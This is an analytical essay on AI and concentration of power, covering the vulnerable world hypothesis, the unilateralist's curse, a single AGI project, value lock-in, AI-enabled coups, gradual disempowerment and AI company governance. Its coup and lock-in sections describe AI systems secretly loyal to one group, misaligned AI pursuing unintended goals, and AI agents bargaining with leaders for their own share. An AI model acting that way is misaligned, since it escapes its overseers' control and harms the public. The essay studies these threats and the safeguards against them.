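An autocracy that recognises the dangers of AI may still use it dangerously. In Beijing, keeping AI under human control may mean keeping it under the party's control, which would do nothing to prevent a permanent tyranny. China's warnings may also be insincere, since it has an interest in persuading a rival that is ahead to slow down. But an essay in the party's own journal is partly addressed to its officials, whom the party has little reason to mislead, and no government gains from losing control of its own AI. The two countries could therefore cooperate to prevent accidents even while each fears what the other would do with a working system.

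The 1972 biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and Soviet leaders broke it on a huge scale, which is a reason not to rely on promises. Agreements to limit long-range missiles worked better, partly because each side could count the other's launchers from space. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons but harder than missiles. Satellites can detect a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The United States and China would need a way to check that without revealing their own secrets.

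## Dangerous technology in many hands, and the case for central authority

An agreement between the United States and China would do little about a weapon that thousands of small groups could make for themselves. Sharing control of a technology, so that many people decide its rules, is different from giving many people access to it. Someone who wants power spread widely therefore need not want everybody to have nuclear designs, pathogens and powerful AI models, even though that may seem to follow.

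### Control and access

Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly, where every member state has one vote, has debated since the 1990s whether they should destroy it, and has let them keep it for approved research. Access to the virus is about as limited as it could be, even though control over it is shared fairly widely among governments, many of which are unelected.

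When a company publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a few executives make the decision, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Democratic control includes the power to reverse a decision, so giving everyone access can leave the public with less control.

Limiting a technology to a few people can also undermine shared control, because those people may stop obeying the rules. This matters little for smallpox, which gives a laboratory no obvious way to govern a country, but exclusive access to the best AI could bring great political power. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests sharing advanced AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors.

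### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) makes the best-known argument for central authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one so far by luck rather than care, and we can't uninvent a technology.

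Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that some metal, glass and a battery were enough to make a nuclear weapon. Szilard could not have explained the danger to colleagues without spreading the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder what the government was hiding, and some would have worked it out.

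The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

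Bostrom sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main protection |
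|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone could build | Policing that stops attacks beforehand |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using a hugely destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Emissions that warm the planet by 15°C rather than 3°C | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
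| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | More caution by everyone able to try it |

The first type is the strongest case against wide access. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. If everyone could make one, about 8,000 people would use it. If only 10,000 people had access, and they were no more dangerous than average, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them would use it.

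Small reductions in the number of potential attackers would help much less. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so a catastrophe might require thousands of attackers or only one. Halving the number of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if too few remain to cause one.

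Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If a single release of an engineered virus could kill billions, one country that failed to monitor its own people would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that other countries would have grounds for complaint even if that country refused to monitor its people because its constitution protected privacy.

The hypothesis leaves largely open who should run these institutions. As Bostrom acknowledges, a single superpower imposing its will on everyone else would in theory meet its requirements, and so might a treaty organisation that answered to elected governments. Central authority would also do little about dangers that its own experts overlook, because even perfectly coordinated leaders would go ahead with a technology they thought was safe.

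### Policing everyone or banning the technology

Bostrom illustrates the necessary policing with a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to officials, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks governments might have to build such a system in advance, even if they hardly used it, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

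He admits that this would make oppression easier and, at worst, could lead to permanent tyranny. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall, and recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

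The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If it stopped 99% of the 8,000 attackers in the earlier example, 80 would remain, and one attacker with a sufficiently deadly virus would be enough. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, officials would have to pick out the attackers from among eight million innocent people.

Cremer and Kemp object that the people who would run the surveillance are often the "Agents of Doom" who create the hazards. They also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They would rather ban or pause dangerous technologies, and they cite a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which the United States had tried in the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research.

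A ban could be much cheaper than policing everyone, since there are far fewer advanced laboratories than people. But governments gave up little when they banned weather modification as a weapon, because it was not especially useful. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which it valued more. A ban on a tempting technology would need inspections and some way of dealing with countries that refused to join. It could therefore replace much of the policing, but not the global governance.

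Bostrom and his critics also agree more than it first appears. He dismisses stopping *all* technological development as unrealistic and extremely harmful, but he favours holding back some of it, such as a laser method of enriching uranium that would make bombs easier to build. They disagree mainly about how often we can recognise a black ball before drawing it. Bans on a few lines of research might be enough if we usually can, but a ban comes too late if the danger becomes clear only after anyone can use the discovery.

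Cremer and Kemp also expect democratic procedures to restrain extreme measures. That may be true in calm periods, but Bostrom thinks that after attacks had destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### The unilateralist's curse

Wide access can be dangerous even if nobody is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of well-meaning scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and in a larger group, that person is more likely to be badly wrong.

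Suppose N people can each carry out a harmful act alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and any of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken action is about 40%. If at least six must agree, it falls to about three in a million. A majority vote follows the middle opinion, which becomes more reliable as the group grows, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most extreme opinion.

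The unilateralist's curse is mainly an argument for making one decision instead of ten, and a dictator can do that too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. In the example, that rule would lower the risk from 40% to 5%. Lowering it further, to three in a million, requires several people to share the decision.

Requiring agreement also blocks good acts. Suppose a useful experiment looks alarming, so that each of the ten people has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The table compares four rules.

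| Rule | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the useful experiment doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 40% | About 6 in a million |
| One chosen person decides | 5% | 30% |
| Six of the ten must agree | About 3 in a million | 15% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 97% |

Giving everyone a veto is therefore safe only if doing nothing is safe. If the proposal is to destroy a stock of weapons or share a vaccine, one mistaken person can block the safer choice. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

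Shared errors make voting less effective. Suppose half of each person's 5% chance of error comes from a mistake that everyone makes together. At least six of the ten will then wrongly agree about 2.5% of the time, thousands of times as often as when their errors were independent. If each person can act alone, the chance that somebody wrongly does so falls to about 25%. Voting is still about ten times safer, but it no longer makes disaster almost impossible. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute, and a vote among people who shared that assumption would not have corrected it.

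The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the simple formula also assumes people ignore what others think. A scientist who knows that nine colleagues could have published a discovery and chose not to has reason to doubt their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues agree, and calculate that people should demand much stronger evidence of a benefit as the number of possible actors grows. This adjustment is hard to make if the research is secret and nobody knows how many others have made the same discovery.

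In practice, scientists have sometimes held off on research until they could discuss its risks together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. But the scientists made these decisions mostly among themselves. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to people able to carry out an act may be biased in its favor, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. It might also be fairer to include everyone who would bear the consequences.

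Mavericks have also done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a vote that included the wider public might have supported Ellsberg.

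### One AI project or several

If several companies can each release a dangerous AI model, a misjudgment by any one of them is enough for it to be released. Some people therefore want to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, into one project. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

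Racing between Western companies gives each of them a reason to neglect safety, and a merger would end most of it. The improvement might be modest, because regulation could also slow the race, and rivals sometimes make each other safer by looking for faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to appear responsible.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen its lead, which would make a pause easier. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a large official project could be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

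Experts disagree even about whether developing AI quickly is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid competition is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps thinks much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other, so faster development could make the world more stable.

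A single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and try harder. The government could instead require several companies to meet high security standards, though Forethought concedes that this might be impossible.

The main argument against a merger is that it concentrates power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would push the project to sell its best systems to the public. The project would also be closer to the government, so neither would be much of a check on the other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved very fast, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened to the whole world, including whether to give any power back.

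Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and their conclusion depends partly on that estimate. Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of that danger but add three percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. The merger would make the world less safe overall if the danger is 5%, because it would lower it by one point, but would be worthwhile if the danger is 50%, because it would lower it by ten.

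80,000 Hours lists other ways concentrated power could reduce the risks from AI. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one group had access to dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it much harder to use AI to make biological weapons.

These benefits mostly come after the struggle for power ends. Until then, the prospect of a single winner could make rivals more willing to gamble or attack, because losing would be so much worse. 80,000 Hours also replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers without a monopoly. Some measures help with both problems. For example, an audit for hidden goals can reveal whether a model is misaligned or has been secretly trained to serve someone. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks overall.

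A monopoly would also leave everyone dependent on one organisation's competence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats deliberate misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure as separate routes to disaster that may need different safeguards. Restricting access helps against misuse, and removing rivals reduces competitive pressure, but neither stops the remaining project from making mistakes.

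Checks inside the project might catch some mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a team separate from the risk managers that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and a plan for responding to attempts by insiders to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such checks would hold once the project became powerful enough to ignore them. Without competitors, a monopoly doesn't have to keep satisfying its customers to survive, so its good behaviour depends on a policy that somebody can change.

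They therefore suggest arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best. Or several companies could keep building their own models, but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Either arrangement could combine strict limits on the most dangerous systems with wide access to safer ones.

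## How a small group could take power and keep it permanently

A single AI project, or a world authority strong enough to police dangerous technology, might do its job well and then refuse to give up power. Tyrants have often refused, but none has ruled the whole world, and most of their regimes fell or softened within a few decades. The chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny depends partly on why earlier tyrannies ended and whether advanced AI would remove those causes.

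### Why past tyrannies ended

Totalitarian regimes try to control almost every part of life, while ordinary authoritarian ones mostly demand obedience. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the worst totalitarian regimes were secure while their founders lived. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany and lost power only because he lost a war. Some officers tried to kill him in July 1944, but Germany was already losing by then. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, although their policies had starved millions of people.

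Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping gradually brought markets back to China. Conditions were comparatively good when these reforms began, so Caplan doubts that economic failure forced them. He thinks the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain totalitarian rule.

Many senior officials had lost faith in the system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime therefore faces what Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma. To survive the next succession, it has to keep its future leaders away from outside influence. But if it cuts off foreign contact, it can't borrow ideas from abroad, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk.

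Tyrants have also depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when the army changed sides on December 22, 1989. He fled the capital the same day.

The evidence comes from only a few cases, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea doesn't fit his account especially well. One family has ruled it since 1948, passing power from father to son twice. The country is isolated and poor, as he would predict, but nobody has overthrown the regime, partly because it has China's support and nuclear weapons. The totalitarian dilemma may therefore take much longer to bring down a regime than the Soviet example suggests.

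### One government or many

A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states could also be stable, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies.

He estimates the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits this involves guesswork, but thinks explicit numbers make disagreements clearer.

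| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

In these estimates, political unification matters far more than technology. They also imply that Caplan sees at most a 20% chance of the world becoming one country, since a 20% chance of unification times a 25% risk if it happens already equals the overall risk of 5%.

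Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect us better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger is that it could decay later, when no free country is left outside it. He adds that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could lead people to create such a government. Cremer and Kemp have much the same worry about emergency powers, although their politics are very different from Caplan's.

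Bostrom also raised the possibility of one country using a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the first country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. His low estimate of the risk in a world of many countries depends heavily on that judgement. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a year or two in AI could be decisive, having many countries would offer much less protection.

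### How AI could preserve a regime

Even a small chance of an unsuitable successor adds up over time. Suppose each ruler governs for 20 years and has a 95% chance of being followed by someone equally committed. The regime then has a 60% chance of lasting 200 years, but only an 8% chance of lasting 1,000. Caplan's suggested solutions include screening officials for hidden doubts and extending the leader's life.

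AI might keep a dictator's instructions in force after the dictator dies. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values indefinitely. An AI system doesn't age, and engineers can store several identical copies and compare them regularly. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most of them are corrupted at once is about one in 100,000. The same arithmetic makes large juries reliable in Condorcet's theorem.

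Besides preserving the dictator's instructions, the system would have to apply them to situations the dictator never imagined, in the way the dictator would have wanted. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. A dictator who got this wrong might lose power to the AI, and people would still not be free. 80,000 Hours points out that fear of this outcome could make people less willing to attempt a takeover with AI.

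A lasting tyranny may not need to rule the whole world. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar suggested that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world's resources between them. It isn't clear that this is technically possible. If it is, competition between governments would no longer weaken the worst of them, and Caplan's 0.1% estimate for a world of many countries would be too low.

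Goldstein and Salib object that the lock-in argument depends on a "dominant institution" with military and economic power that nobody can challenge. No such institution has ever existed. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to create one, since contracts, laws and elections already let them make binding but temporary deals. Both points are reasonable, and *AGI and Lock-In* is mainly about what is technically feasible rather than what people will choose. But a dominant institution could also arise without most people's agreement.

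### Taking power with few helpers

On August 19, 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They controlled the army, the police and the KGB, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A plot is much less likely to succeed if it needs many people. If each person has an independent 10% chance of refusing to take part, the chance that everyone goes along is 81% for two people but only 12% for 20. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could eventually replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. After taking power, a ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI, and would then depend on almost nobody.

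They identify three risk factors, and propose safeguards against each.

| Risk factor | Why it matters | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in government or the military are openly loyal to one leader | The leader no longer has to persuade soldiers and officials | Rules that put the law above any leader's orders; several suppliers of military AI; no single person in command of enough of it to stage a coup |
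| AI systems are secretly loyal to one person or group | Institutions may rely on systems that will later turn against them | Independent audits of models and their training; security measures that also bind senior executives |
| A few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI | They could plan and act far better than anyone trying to stop them | Access for several independent bodies; disclosure of what models can do and how companies use their computing power |

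The argument assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, and the first two risks also require governments or armies to rely on such systems. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. This record is reassuring about the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about a time when plotters need few accomplices, since coups may be rare partly because many people would have to join in.

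A powerful leader could also remove the safeguards on the way to taking power. Forethought replies that no one could remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. It adds that almost every powerful person has reason to support the safeguards now, before anyone knows who would win.

Some safeguards reduce one danger but increase another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more power to abuse. Audits for secret loyalties could also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to disable its systems if a government misused them. Dividing oversight among a legislature, courts and outside auditors would help, as long as no one person could control them all.

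### When states no longer need their citizens

People could also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Officials can refuse to carry out a cruel policy, and a government that mistreats everyone risks a revolt. The paper argues that this dependence may matter more than elections in keeping governments under citizens' control.

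If AI does most of the work, the government can live on taxes from AI profits, and machines can increasingly staff its offices and security forces. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that profit from AI can then spend the money on influencing politics, which makes it harder to slow the process.

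Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably and still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to write and explain the laws, and voters can't follow or change most decisions. In the worse one, people can no longer secure land, energy or food against competition from machines. The worse outcome could kill a large part of humanity. The milder one might not be a tyranny, but it would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if people permanently lost the ability to shape their future.

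David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He fears that millions of unemployed people with time to protest would make a country hard to govern, and that states that restricted civil liberties would then have an advantage. He also thinks owning things may not protect people for long. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others.

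History supports part of this argument. Governments have often extended rights when they needed soldiers and skilled workers. But Stalin's Soviet Union needed huge numbers of both and gave them no political power. A state's dependence on its citizens seems to limit how badly it can treat all of them at once, but doesn't seem to be enough to make it democratic.

There is also evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet pensions and health care take up a large share of public spending in most rich democracies, and politicians are afraid to cut them. The comparison is imperfect, because workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. Still, it counts against the idea that people lose all influence as soon as they stop producing.

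Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the gradual scenarios include many feedback loops that worsen the problem but none that slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs can organise, strike and vote while employers still need them. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but governments might respond to an upheaval with the restrictions that Duvenaud fears.

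### If nobody fears a revolt

Goldstein and Salib describe a well-known model by Acemoglu and Robinson of the link between revolt and the vote. In the model, the rich control the government and want to keep taxes low. The poor can revolt only at certain times, such as after a lost war or during a depression. A revolt destroys part of the country's wealth, so both sides could do better by making a deal. The rich can promise to share more, but everyone knows they will want to break the promise once the danger of revolt has passed.

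Suppose the poor receive 40 a year without redistribution, 60 with it, and 50 after a successful revolution. If the rich share only when a revolt threatens, which happens one year in ten, the poor get 60 in the year of the threat and an average of 42 a year afterwards. By the third year, their total income is lower than if they had revolted. If the poor can vote, they can set taxes and expect 60 every year, so they have no reason to revolt. Democracy leaves the rich worse off, but a revolution would cost them even more.

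In the model, the rich extend the vote when the threat of revolt is serious but temporary. If a revolt were possible nine years in ten, the poor would get an average of 58 from the promise alone, so the rich would not need to grant the vote. If a revolt were never possible, the rich would not need to offer anything.

There is some evidence that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe. The threat of revolution explains less well why women gained the vote, since few governments feared that women would take up arms. Party competition, war and changing moral beliefs must also have mattered.

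AI could make revolts nearly impossible through surveillance and automated security forces. Under the model, today's autocrats would then have no reason to share power. In existing democracies, the outcome depends on how easily elites could take the vote back. Goldstein and Salib say this would require broad consent or a coup, which is a strong protection as long as coups are difficult. If Forethought is right, the same technology would also make coups easier, weakening this protection too.

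Goldstein and Salib doubt that the threat will disappear. New technology might give ordinary people more powerful weapons, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and leaders would then have more to fear from them. This is possible, but if the public can restrain its government only because anyone can build a weapon of mass destruction, one existential risk has replaced another. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own and bargain with leaders for a share of the wealth. That would restrain a dictator but not necessarily help humans. Hadshar mentioned a more hopeful possibility to Qureshi, that AI tools might help large numbers of people coordinate peacefully and much faster than they can now.

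### Would elections keep their force?

The main reply to gradual disempowerment is that voters will not allow it. Goldstein and Salib expect people who lose their jobs to demand redistribution, and democracies to provide it because so many voters would want it at once. People would still have money to spend, so companies would still have to make what people want.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work on rentier states Kulveit and colleagues cite, was describing countries that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. Gulf governments usually own their oil, whereas a government that taxed AI would depend on the owners of AI, who could refuse to pay or stop production. Norway also has a lot of oil, yet its government remains very responsive to its citizens. Even if one company owned all the AI, Goldstein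 and Salib argue, most voters would not be its shareholders and could easily vote to seize its profits. Selectorate theory predicts that a leader who needs a majority to stay in office would have a strong incentive to agree.

Whether AI income would affect a government the way oil income does depends on who owns the AI. The government needs the cooperation of millions of people if millions own it, but if only a few do, the government depends on those few, and other citizens gain no leverage from paying taxes. If the state seized the AI company, citizens would still lack that leverage, because the state would own the source of most of its income, much like a Gulf monarchy. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its government still needs people to work, pay taxes and defend the country.

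So the reply depends on elections continuing to determine what governments do. Hadshar imagines countries like the United States keeping the vote while small groups within the parties use AI systems built by large companies to choose candidates who suit those companies. The candidates compete to offer the largest state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. In this scenario, Goldstein and Salib are right about redistribution, but the public still loses control.

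Duvenaud describes another way elections could stop giving voters control. Politicians might sincerely promise to keep humans in charge, win, and then find that they can't do so without losing to foreign competitors. He told Wiblin that voters would become more and more frustrated because no party could deliver what they had chosen. Replacing a country's leaders would not remove this limit on what it could do alone, but an agreement between countries might.

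Elections may also be too infrequent. If technology moved ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, a four-year term would cover 40 years of change at today's pace. A new government might be unable to reverse its predecessor's most important decisions.

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that if AI systems gained the vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and buy the election. They suggest limiting the AI share of the vote, or denying the vote to systems that merely do what their owners want, and writing such rules into the constitution.

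Voters could probably protect themselves if they acted early. While employers and armies still need people, a majority can tax AI, spread its ownership and limit any one person's control over it, and officials have strong reasons to comply. Once employers and armies no longer need people, the majority may still want the same things but have no way to enforce them. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest for countries that make these changes in time, but voters' self-interest doesn't guarantee that countries will do so.

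### Democracies that are already weakening

Recent data give some reason to doubt that democracies will be at their strongest when this happens. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The level of democracy the average person lives under had fallen back to where it was in 1978. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem did not class the United States as a liberal democracy, one with strong courts and civil liberties as well as free elections. V-Dem found democracy declining in nearly a quarter of countries, and six of the ten newest cases were in Europe and North America.

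Figures based on population look worse but depend heavily on a few large countries. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem estimates that 74% of people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, although India holds competitive elections. Reclassifying India alone as a democracy would lower the 74% to about 56%.

These ratings also rely largely on the judgement of experts, who may have become more pessimistic. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. According to Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, who leads V-Dem, says the present wave of decline is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually involves less violence and less complete control. Few democracies decline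 all the way to dictatorship.

Democracies sometimes recover after their governments undermine them. Poland's government spent eight years weakening the courts and taking over public broadcasting, but voters removed it in 2023. The possibility of recovery has made fragile democracies much less dangerous. Suppose a democracy has a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapsed one has a 2% chance of recovering each year. In the long run, the country will be democratic about 80% of the time. If AI makes recovery impossible, the same democracy has a 61% chance of lasting a century and only an 8% chance of lasting five centuries.

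A permanent dictatorship in one small country would be terrible for its people but would not be an existential catastrophe. The danger to humanity is greatest in the countries that lead in AI, because a new ruler there might be able to dominate other countries. For this risk, the decline in democracy that V-Dem reports in the United States matters more than the worldwide average.

A democracy can also vote to end itself. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by more than two to one to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was hardly free, since the government had excluded the Communist deputies and filled the building with armed supporters. But it followed constitutional procedure closely enough for many officials to accept it.

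Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. This permanent rule keeps rulers and policies open to change, so it isn't lock-in in the harmful sense. It works only if judges, soldiers and officials are willing to enforce it against a popular government. If AI systems take over their work, enforcement will depend on how companies and governments design those systems.

Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. This would be a good defence against a general who ignored parliament, but not against a parliament that legally gave a leader unlimited power, because a system trained only to obey the law would obey the new law too. Developers could train AI to refuse any order that would end free elections, as some human officials would. But somebody would have to decide in advance which orders those were, and would gain a kind of veto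 over elected governments.

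## Ownership of AI companies and their influence on public decisions

For now, the companies that build frontier AI decide which orders it will refuse, how fast to train new models, and when to release them. A few executives make most of these decisions, and how much power they hold depends on who can overrule them.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. But at several AI companies, the founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders of Meta combined, and Google's two founders together can do the same at Alphabet, its parent company.

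Anthropic adopted a dual-class share structure when it began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that its seven co-founders control a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything but no right to profits. They keep this vote even if they give away 98% of their other shares, and lose it only when fewer than three of them remain. If most of them can't agree how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. When most of them do agree, shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares but can't change the result.

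The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust to keep itself to its mission of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its members include a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

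The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), reports that the trust needs a board committee's approval to choose one of the trust's four directors, or to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. The founders elect the other three directors, so they need the support of only one of the trust's four for a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

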